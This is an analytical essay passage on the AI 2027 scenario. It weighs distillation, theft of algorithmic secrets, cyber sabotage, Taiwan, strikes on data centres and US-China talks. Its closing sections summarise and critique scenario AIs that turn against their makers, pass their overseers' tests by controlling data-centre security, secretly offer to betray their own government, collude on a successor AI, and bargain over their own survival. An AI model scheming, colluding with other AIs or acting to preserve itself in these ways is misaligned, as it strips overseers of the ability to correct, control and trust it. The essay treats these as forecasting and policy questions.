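The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures can't be added together. The September accusations also describe a new method, in which Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed their own customers' questions to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept the exchanges as training data. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic accused Xiaomi and Z.ai (under its older name, Zhipu) of similar practices. Anthropic also said that SenseTime had bought Claude transcripts from data sellers, according to the same report.

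Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, a Romanian article based on CNBC's reporting, says that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond to CNBC. It also quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who claims that Moonshot used the newest version of Claude without permission in developing Kimi K3. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that one distillation case involved its strongest class of models, Fable and Mythos.

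The companies' silence doesn't prove the charges, and Anthropic has an interest in making them because it competes with these companies and supports export controls. In February it argued that Chinese labs' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, and therefore did not show that the controls had failed. American security agencies have made similar accusations, which strengthens the claim that distillation happens. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies' September advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much of China's progress comes from distillation.

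Anthropic's numbers give some reason to doubt that the volume of exchanges decides the result. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges in the February accusation and DeepSeek for about 1%. Two months later DeepSeek released V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested by then. This is only weak evidence, because DeepSeek may have used other American models or used its exchanges better.

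An experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026) gives a better idea of what a model can learn from the exchanges. The researchers trained a small open model, with 3 billion parameters, on worked answers from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, rose from under 1% to between 52 and 55%, compared with 3% when it trained on questions and final answers alone. On MATH, which uses harder competition problems, it scored 11% with final answers alone and between 12 and 16% with worked answers. Including the reasoning therefore added about 50 points on the easier test but at most 5 on the harder one. A model this small has less capacity to learn than one like Kimi K3, so the exact figures don't carry over to Chinese flagship models.

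*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) offers a reason distilled models can do worse on long tasks than their benchmark scores suggest. A model trained by reinforcement learning practises on situations it gets itself into, including its own mistakes, so it learns to recover from them. Distilled models see few of those mistakes because they learn by imitating finished answers.

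Distillation probably shortens the lag by some months for a company that already has good researchers and enough chips to train. It is also hard to stop. Uren describes a grey market in which Chinese users buy access to Claude for 70 to 90% below the official price, and resellers cover part of their costs by selling logs of the conversations. The users include professors, students and programmers, so the logs would exist even if no lab ordered them. Uren expects anything short of an outright ban to have a limited effect.

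In AI 2027, distillation could not have replaced the theft in February, because OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house. In July 2027, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, which is better than the typical OpenBrain employee. A real DeepCent would start collecting the model's answers within days, as MiniMax allegedly did with Claude. The story leaves out this distillation, which could make China's lag in August short even without stolen weights.

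Greenblatt thought Dean's security forecast had a related gap because it ignored the possibility of distilling the results of reinforcement learning. If most of a future model's value comes from reinforcement learning, a thief who already has a good base model could use the stronger model's outputs instead of stealing the 10-terabyte file. An insider with ordinary access might be able to copy enough of those outputs. Greenblatt thought this would make a moderate difference to the forecast, but he was unsure how much of the value would come from reinforcement learning.

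### Taking the know-how instead

Algorithmic secrets are a better substitute than distillation for a country that wants to build its own next model, because they improve every model it trains afterwards. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to this kind of know-how. It reports that from 2012 to 2023 better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so the same chips could do nearly three times as much each year as the year before.

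At that rate, six months of algorithmic know-how lets each chip do the work of about 1.7 chips. If China really were six months behind, stealing all of that know-how would be like adding 70% to its stock of chips, or about twice the compute that smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. This estimate is generous, because thieves get secrets in pieces and need researchers and chips to use them.

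Know-how is also harder to guard than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who do not discuss AI 2027, identify 44 ways to obtain it. The specialists they consulted rated routes that rely on people as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. Staff reveal information in conversations and at conferences, which technical controls do little to prevent. The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the two highest security levels, companies would have to isolate buildings, vet staff to government standards and restrict travel, which would change how researchers work and might need government help.

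A company could reasonably protect its weights at level four and its know-how at level two, according to the same study. OpenBrain is in a similar position in May 2027. Officials are satisfied with the protection of its weights, but its staff still go to parties and share homes with employees of rival companies. Dean thinks a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might have bought important secrets in early 2025. He expects about 2,000 people to have broad access in 2026, 200 in 2027 and 100 by the end of that year, and he doesn't expect secrets to be fully protected until 2028.

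China could get some of the same knowledge without a break-in by hiring American companies' employees. Dean estimates that in late 2024 about 1,000 employees of a leading American company could reproduce important secrets from memory. New hires would also know which experiments failed, something rarely found in stolen documents. But their knowledge goes out of date quickly, and each person knows less of the research once a company divides it among separate groups. Hiring should therefore help China most before 2027 and least during the takeoff.

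These routes support Max Harms's view that Beijing might rather keep its spies in place than lose them over a single file.

### The story without the theft

Suppose DeepCent never gets Agent-2 and stays six months behind. The table compares the two versions in August 2027, assuming that OpenBrain's multiplier rises evenly between the dates AI 2027 gives.

| August 2027 | With the theft | Without it |
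|---|---|---|
| DeepCent's lag | 2 months | 6 months |
| DeepCent's multiplier | 10 | Between 3 and 4 |
| OpenBrain's lead in ordinary research | About 3 years | About 5 years |

Spies and distillation would probably make the second column less bleak for China, while its shortage of chips would make it worse.

Much of the American story doesn't change. OpenBrain still builds Agent-3 in March, automates its research and creates Agent-4, because none of that depends on a Chinese rival being close behind. Agent-4 still turns against its makers because of how it was trained. OpenBrain still has American competitors, whose models in July are close to its own from January. Those companies would be about as far behind as DeepCent, so OpenBrain would still face commercial pressure to keep going.

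Without the theft, the American cyberattacks on DeepCent in February would have no cause, and neither would the immediate moves around Taiwan. The government would also have less reason to put military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team that month. It might do so later anyway, since in August the White House tightens export controls and wiretaps employees mainly because AI is advancing so fast. Officials who feared China could still cite its national project, if Beijing had built one.

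Without the theft, Beijing would be under more pressure to act. A leader who is six months behind and falling further has more reason to want a treaty and more reason to consider force. In AI 2027, China's leaders are already considering both in August despite a successful theft, so the later diplomacy would still happen without it, perhaps in a more desperate form.

A longer lead would affect the October vote on Agent-4 most. The committee votes 6 to 4 to carry on, so one changed vote would produce a tie, and a six-month lead is a better argument for pausing than a lead of two or three months. Members could still vote to carry on because of American rivals or because they trust OpenBrain's tests, so a longer lead would make the race ending less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

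The slowdown ending would also be easier for the Americans. In AI 2027, pausing to build a safer model uses up OpenBrain's lead, and the two sides are about level by December. If the pause used up the same two or three months of a six-month lead, OpenBrain would still be about three months ahead. Its safety researchers could then spend longer on the new model, and the President would have less need to take other companies' compute to stay ahead.

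## Judging the path to conflict over Taiwan, cyberattacks and data centres

The theft of Agent-2 also starts the confrontation between the two governments. In AI 2027, Washington responds with cyberattacks, both countries move forces around Taiwan, the Pentagon plans strikes on Chinese data centres, and Beijing's offers of a treaty fail. War does not break out in either ending. A few leaders decide each of these steps, so it helps to ask what each leader would have to believe, and what he would gain and risk. Trends in chips or test scores are little help in judging these decisions.

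### Cyberattacks after the theft

To order the attack on DeepCent, the President would have to believe that Beijing was behind the theft, that hackers could do real damage, and that China would not respond with something worse. The attack could not undo China's copying of the weights. At most, it could delay DeepCent's work on Agent-2 and discourage another theft.

Earlier presidents handled Chinese theft differently. After the theft of the American government's personnel records in 2015, Barack Obama threatened sanctions, and that September he and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The United States has retaliated with cyberattacks against weaker countries, as it did in 2019 after Iran shot down an American drone. Sabotaging a leading Chinese company would be a bigger step, though a President who had just lost a model like Agent-2 might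 well do it.

The President's two aims also conflict. An attack can discourage Beijing only if Beijing notices it, but Dean expects the best early sabotage to stay hidden, because a lasting bug can delay a rival's research for weeks or months.

In his security supplement, Dean forecasts how much each side's sabotage slows the other, measured as the share of the rival's research speed multiplier that the attacks remove. The table sets his forecasts beside each side's hacking horizon, the length of hacking task that its best AI completes in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a team of five top professionals would need.

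| | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's hacking horizon | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| DeepCent's hacking horizon | 2 hours | 10 hours | 100 hours | 4,000 hours |
| OpenBrain's advantage | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 4 times | 50 times |
| Slowdown of DeepCent | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| Slowdown of OpenBrain | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

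A 40% slowdown is large. Without American sabotage, DeepCent's multiplier in December 2027 would have been about 333 instead of 200. OpenBrain's would have been about 1,050 without sabotage, instead of 1,000.

Dean based the link between the hacking advantage and the slowdown on the same ten-person poll he used for his forecasts about spies and security. He asked how far ahead American hacking AI would have to be for sabotage to add a month to the American lead within three months, which he treats as a slowdown of about a third. The average answer was 23 times, a level OpenBrain would pass around November 2027 on his figures. In February its advantage is only about 2.5 times, so the failure of the President's attacks in the story broadly fits his estimates.

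A single outlier could produce that average. If nine people had answered "5 times" and one had answered "187 times", the average would also have been about 23. Dean interprets the result as anything from 10 to 50 times.

A footnote also gives an example in which Chinese sabotage cuts OpenBrain's August multiplier from 27.78 to 25, a 10% slowdown, but the table has 3%. Dean probably took the 10% from the row for DeepCent. The slowdown ending of AI 2027 fits the threshold even less well. In December 2027 the two sides' models are about level, yet American attacks slow DeepCent by 25%. By February 2028 the slowdown is 40%, with multipliers of only 200 and 150. This is partly because the slowdown figures include the effect of defensive work. DeepCent has to test each dataset many times in case someone has poisoned it, which slows its research even if no attack succeeds. OpenBrain also has five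 times the compute, so it can run far more hacking agents.

Attackers on both sides may be stronger than Dean assumes. In a response to AI 2027, Gatlen argues that the weaker AI could still do catastrophic harm, for instance by getting China to threaten American labs or bomb their data centres. If so, a 5% slowdown understates the danger to OpenBrain, because it includes only the effect of Chinese hacking.

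Cutting the zone at Tianwan off from outside networks would not make it safe either. The Stuxnet worm reached Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection, and probably destroyed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges by early 2010. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that American intelligence staff intercepted network equipment in transit and planted spying tools in it. Much of the zone's hardware would be smuggled, so it would pass through many hands. AI 2027 raises this risk only in February 2028, when the Americans see the incoming chips, the few people on site and the power supply as the most promising ways in.

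Stuxnet also shows the limits of sabotage, since Iran replaced the centrifuges and kept enriching uranium. Dean expects AI to favour defenders from 2028. His low figures for early 2027 are reasonable, but the 40% is little more than a guess. If American sabotage had slowed DeepCent by 40% in August instead of 10%, its multiplier would have been about 6.7, and it would have trailed OpenBrain by about three and a half months instead of two.

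### Taiwan

Moving forces near Taiwan is the most ordinary step in the sequence. China held large drills around the island on 1 and 2 April 2025, just before AI 2027 came out, and again in late December that year. So another drill in 2027 would be weak evidence for the scenario unless officials linked it to AI or chips.

In AI 2027, Chinese party members first raise the idea of attacking or blockading Taiwan in mid-2026, and hawks press for action in August 2027 because TSMC still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. The hawks would have to believe that stopping TSMC would hurt the United States more than China, and soon enough to matter.

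The table tests this using the stocks from the story. American purchases are assumed to be 70% of the 57 million H100-equivalents that Dean expects the world to add in 2027. For China, the table uses actual 2026 purchases, of which China would keep the chips Huawei makes domestically.

| H100-equivalents | American companies | China |
|---|---|---|
| Stock in August 2027 | 58 million | 8 million |
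| New chips a year with TSMC | 40 million | 1.1 million |
| New chips a year without TSMC | Up to 8 million | 0.9 million |

The hawks are right that America would lose a larger share of its new chips, at least four-fifths compared with about a fifth for China. But America would keep the chips it already has, about seven times as many as China has, and could still buy more new ones each year than China makes. The estimate of what America could buy is an upper limit, because a war could also disrupt Korean memory and shipping. TSMC's factories in Arizona might keep running, but in 2025 they were still sending their most advanced AI chips to Taiwan for packaging.

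Stopping TSMC would therefore keep the American lead from growing but would not close it. That would help a Chinese leader who expected the contest to last into the 2030s, when China might make far more of its own chips, but not one who expected it to end by December 2027. The chip argument for attacking Taiwan is strongest if AI develops more slowly than in AI 2027.

China could not count on taking over the factories either. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them unable to operate, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that TSMC and ASML could disable the most advanced lithography machines remotely.

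For China, the risks of invading Taiwan are much clearer than the gains. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, including nearly 17% of China's economic output in the first year. CSIS ran a war game of an invasion 24 times for a 2023 report, and China failed to take the island in most runs, though all sides suffered heavy losses. An invasion would also take months to prepare, in full view of American satellites. In AI 2027, only four months pass between the hawks' proposal and superintelligence.

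Specialists on Taiwan generally think that Beijing's decision about whether to go to war over the island depends less on chips than on politics and military readiness. David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations (not the American investor of the same name) argued in 2023, two years before AI 2027 came out, that China's reliance on Taiwanese chips would neither prevent a war nor cause one.

The US intelligence agencies take a similar view. In their annual threat assessment of March 2026, they judged that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. They expected Beijing to weigh the readiness of its forces, politics in Taiwan and whether the United States would intervene. The Pentagon had reported in December 2025 that China expected to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. That is compatible with the agencies'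 assessment, which covers China's intentions rather than its capability. China's forces also lost their most senior general in January 2026, when the authorities put Zhang Youxia under investigation.

One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's post about compute, was surprised that it didn't include a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2025 or 2026, after which "all bets would be off". No invasion came in 2025 or in the first eleven months of 2026. The omission is not a mistake, because a forecast that follows one likely path should leave out events its authors think improbable. But even a small chance of war makes the scenario's shares of compute for 2027 less certain than they look, because so much of the world's supply comes from Taiwan.

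### Strikes on data centres

It is easy to believe that the Pentagon would plan conventional strikes on Chinese data centres, because armed forces draw up many plans they never use. To order the strikes, a President would have to believe that China was about to overtake the United States, that bombing would prevent it, and that a country with some 600 nuclear warheads would not retaliate in kind.

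In AI 2027, China has put about 60% of its compute in one zone, which protects it against hackers but makes it more vulnerable to missiles. Bombs would therefore do much more damage than hackers. Destroying the zone would leave China with about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, or 4% of the world's total. Even if DeepCent got all of them, OpenBrain's compute advantage would grow from twofold to fivefold. By the formula that relates compute to lag, this would add about four and a half months to the American lead once the new ratio had taken full effect. OpenBrain has Agent-2 running or training in five huge data centres in March 2027, so China would have to hit several sites on American soil to do similar damage.

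In the nearest historical precedent, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, before it could test a bomb, but decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964. China had no nuclear weapons then. More recently, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, but Iran was already at war with the United States, and those data centres were not beside nuclear reactors. China, but not the United States, has accepted an addition to the Geneva Conventions that forbids attacks near nuclear power stations if they could release radiation.

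In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". They argue that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, so each would sabotage a rival project that came close. If everyone knows this, nobody has much reason to rush. They describe a ladder of possible responses that rises from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. To keep deterrence stable, they suggest that states make this ladder clear to each other and build data centres away from cities. They also propose keeping AI out of the hands of terrorists and making chips domestically.

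Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that a missile launch is easy to see, while AI progress is gradual and mostly hidden, so neither side would know when to act. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND point out that nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas this proposal relies on attacking first. They also question whether sabotage could stop a project with many sites, and whether anyone would believe a threat that risked a major war. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja have replied that spies can learn a good deal about AI companies, and that deterrence is still better than the alternatives.

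None of these critics was writing about AI 2027, but its plot is closer to their view than to Hendrycks's. AI 2027 cites the proposal at the point where China considers war in December 2027, commenting that the logic of nuclear deterrence applies "to some extent". But in the scenario the threat doesn't stop anyone. In October 2027 a newspaper reveals Agent-4, so Beijing doesn't need spies to know how far the Americans have got, yet it joins other governments in demanding a pause and does not attack. In February 2028 China hints at war, possibly nuclear, and the President decides to race anyway because he thinks he could probably make a deal before the conflict went that far.

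The story is plausible here because an American strike could destroy most of DeepCent's compute, while a Chinese strike would probably leave OpenBrain able to continue. This kind of deterrence would work better between countries whose projects were equally vulnerable, and it would need agreement on what counts as going too far.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In the story, China gives up little by offering a treaty, since it is behind. To offer one, the General Secretary would have to believe that he was going to lose or that his own AI might escape control, and by November 2027 he believes both. The American side has more to give up. To accept, the President would have to believe that a verified pause was worth more than a lead of two or three months, and that Beijing would not cheat. In the race ending he doesn't, although most of the public wants him to negotiate.

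His refusal depends partly on the idea that whoever builds the most advanced AI first wins everything. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes this as a common belief among American policymakers and think tanks and criticises it for treating the competition as zero-sum. A President who thought a three-month lead would have little lasting effect would think he had less to lose by pausing.

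Diplomats consider more options in the slowdown ending: merging the two countries' research into one project, setting up an inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, or halting AI development altogether. Technical tools for checking compliance exist, but neither government trusts them enough, and neither wants to look weak. In June 2028, American diplomats warn their Chinese counterparts that DeepCent-2 is probably working against its makers, and offer to prove it if they can examine its weights. Beijing suspects a trick and refuses. Beijing then runs tests that the Americans designed, using its own older models, and DeepCent-2 passes, perhaps because it controls security at the data centres.

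Real diplomacy started earlier. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and announced a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council used "AI" in both places (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not mean the two countries are negotiating about the kind of AI in the story.

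The agreed wording provides for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a line of communication for incidents, but does not limit training or chips. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting, due the following week in Shenzhen, to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge of them. He also said that their interests would not always coincide. In September Trump was reluctant to add new restrictions because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which is close to the reasoning in the story's race ending.

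The dialogue is progress compared with the failed overtures in the scenario's August 2027. Trump and Xi were about to meet for the third time in 2026, with a fourth meeting expected in December, so a serious Chinese offer would at least reach the President. The channel could also help if an AI attacked a foreign network without orders, since each government could tell the other that it had not authorised the attack. It would not help with a deliberate theft. It also works only if both sides answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

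Whether the talks could lead to a treaty will depend on verification. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that a deal does not have to wait for futuristic technology, because both countries could give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the dialogue to prepare ways of checking compliance and to draft joint guidelines for rapid AI progress. In AI 2027, the treaty talks break down over verification, so these proposals are directly relevant. But they would be hard to apply to a secret national project in a guarded zone, and auditors can inspect only the chips they know about. Estimates of China's smuggled chips vary so widely that a false declaration could hide more than a million H100-equivalents.

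American companies have also shown more support for preparing for a slowdown than AI 2027 predicted. Choussat and Khoja report that in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. In the race ending, OpenBrain's leaders tell the President not to stop. The real companies might still do the same, because supporting research into tools for a slowdown is much easier than accepting one while ahead.

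*AI 2027* does not recommend the refusals it describes. In July 2026, the team behind it called for a verified slowdown that would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox describe the result, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which a verified deal between the United States and China bans runaway intelligence explosions and superintelligence arrives in 2040. *Plan A* describes what the team wants to happen, so it doesn't replace their forecast of what would happen by default.

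### The bargain between the AIs

Both endings of AI 2027 resolve the conflict through a bargain between the two countries' AIs. In the slowdown ending, the American AI, Safer-4, tells the White House that the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, has secretly offered to betray China. The AIs design a new AI, Consensus-1, and chips that can run nothing else, to enforce both that deal and the public treaty.

Each country then replaces its old chips in stages, so that neither gains an advantage by stopping halfway. They don't have to find every hidden chip, because once most chips on both sides run Consensus-1, anyone who broke the treaty would have to fight their own infrastructure first. The race ending uses much the same method.

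Gatlen, who was responding mainly to the race ending, thinks the AIs have reasons to cooperate but doubts that they could carry it out. He raises several difficulties:

- **Checking.** A weaker AI could not tell whether a stronger one was hiding something in the successor they designed together. Like the buyer of a used car, it would demand a better price to cover the risk, perhaps more than the stronger AI would pay.
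- **Combining goals.** An AI's values are spread through its whole network, so extracting them and merging them with another AI's may be extremely hard. He puts the chance that this would take Agent-5 more than a year at 90%, which he describes as an intuition.
- **Time.** Designing and testing the successor could take long enough for people to become suspicious or for someone to build a stronger AI.

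He suggests a simpler deal. Suppose open conflict would destroy both AIs half the time, with Agent-5 winning 40% of the time and the Chinese AI 10%. They could instead agree to a lottery that deletes the Chinese AI with 80% probability and Agent-5 with 20%. Each would double its chance of surviving, and neither would have to merge its goals with the other's. But he sees no way to enforce this deal either, since each AI would have to trust that the draw was fair and that the loser had been deleted.

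Gatlen's point about checking is strongest in the race ending, where Agent-5 makes research 1,000 times as fast in December 2027 and DeepCent's model makes it 200 times as fast. In the slowdown ending the multipliers are 200 and 150 in February 2028, so the Chinese AI would have a better chance of spotting a trick. His estimate for combining goals conflicts with the story's premise that Agent-4 comes to understand its own workings in detail and builds Agent-5 on that understanding. Agent-5 would therefore start with much of the problem solved. Any reason to doubt that premise is also a reason to doubt the bargain.

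The staged replacement of chips deals with some of his worries about enforcement, because neither AI has to delete itself trusting that the other will do the same. It doesn't protect against a flaw that the stronger AI has hidden in Consensus-1. It also requires both governments to replace their chips on the advice of AIs they cannot check, only weeks after a summit at which Beijing refused to let the Americans examine its model.

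The peaceful outcome of the slowdown ending depends on the AIs making a deal, which is one of the least certain steps in the story. Without a deal, the two countries would have robot armies, superhuman military advisers and no treaty.
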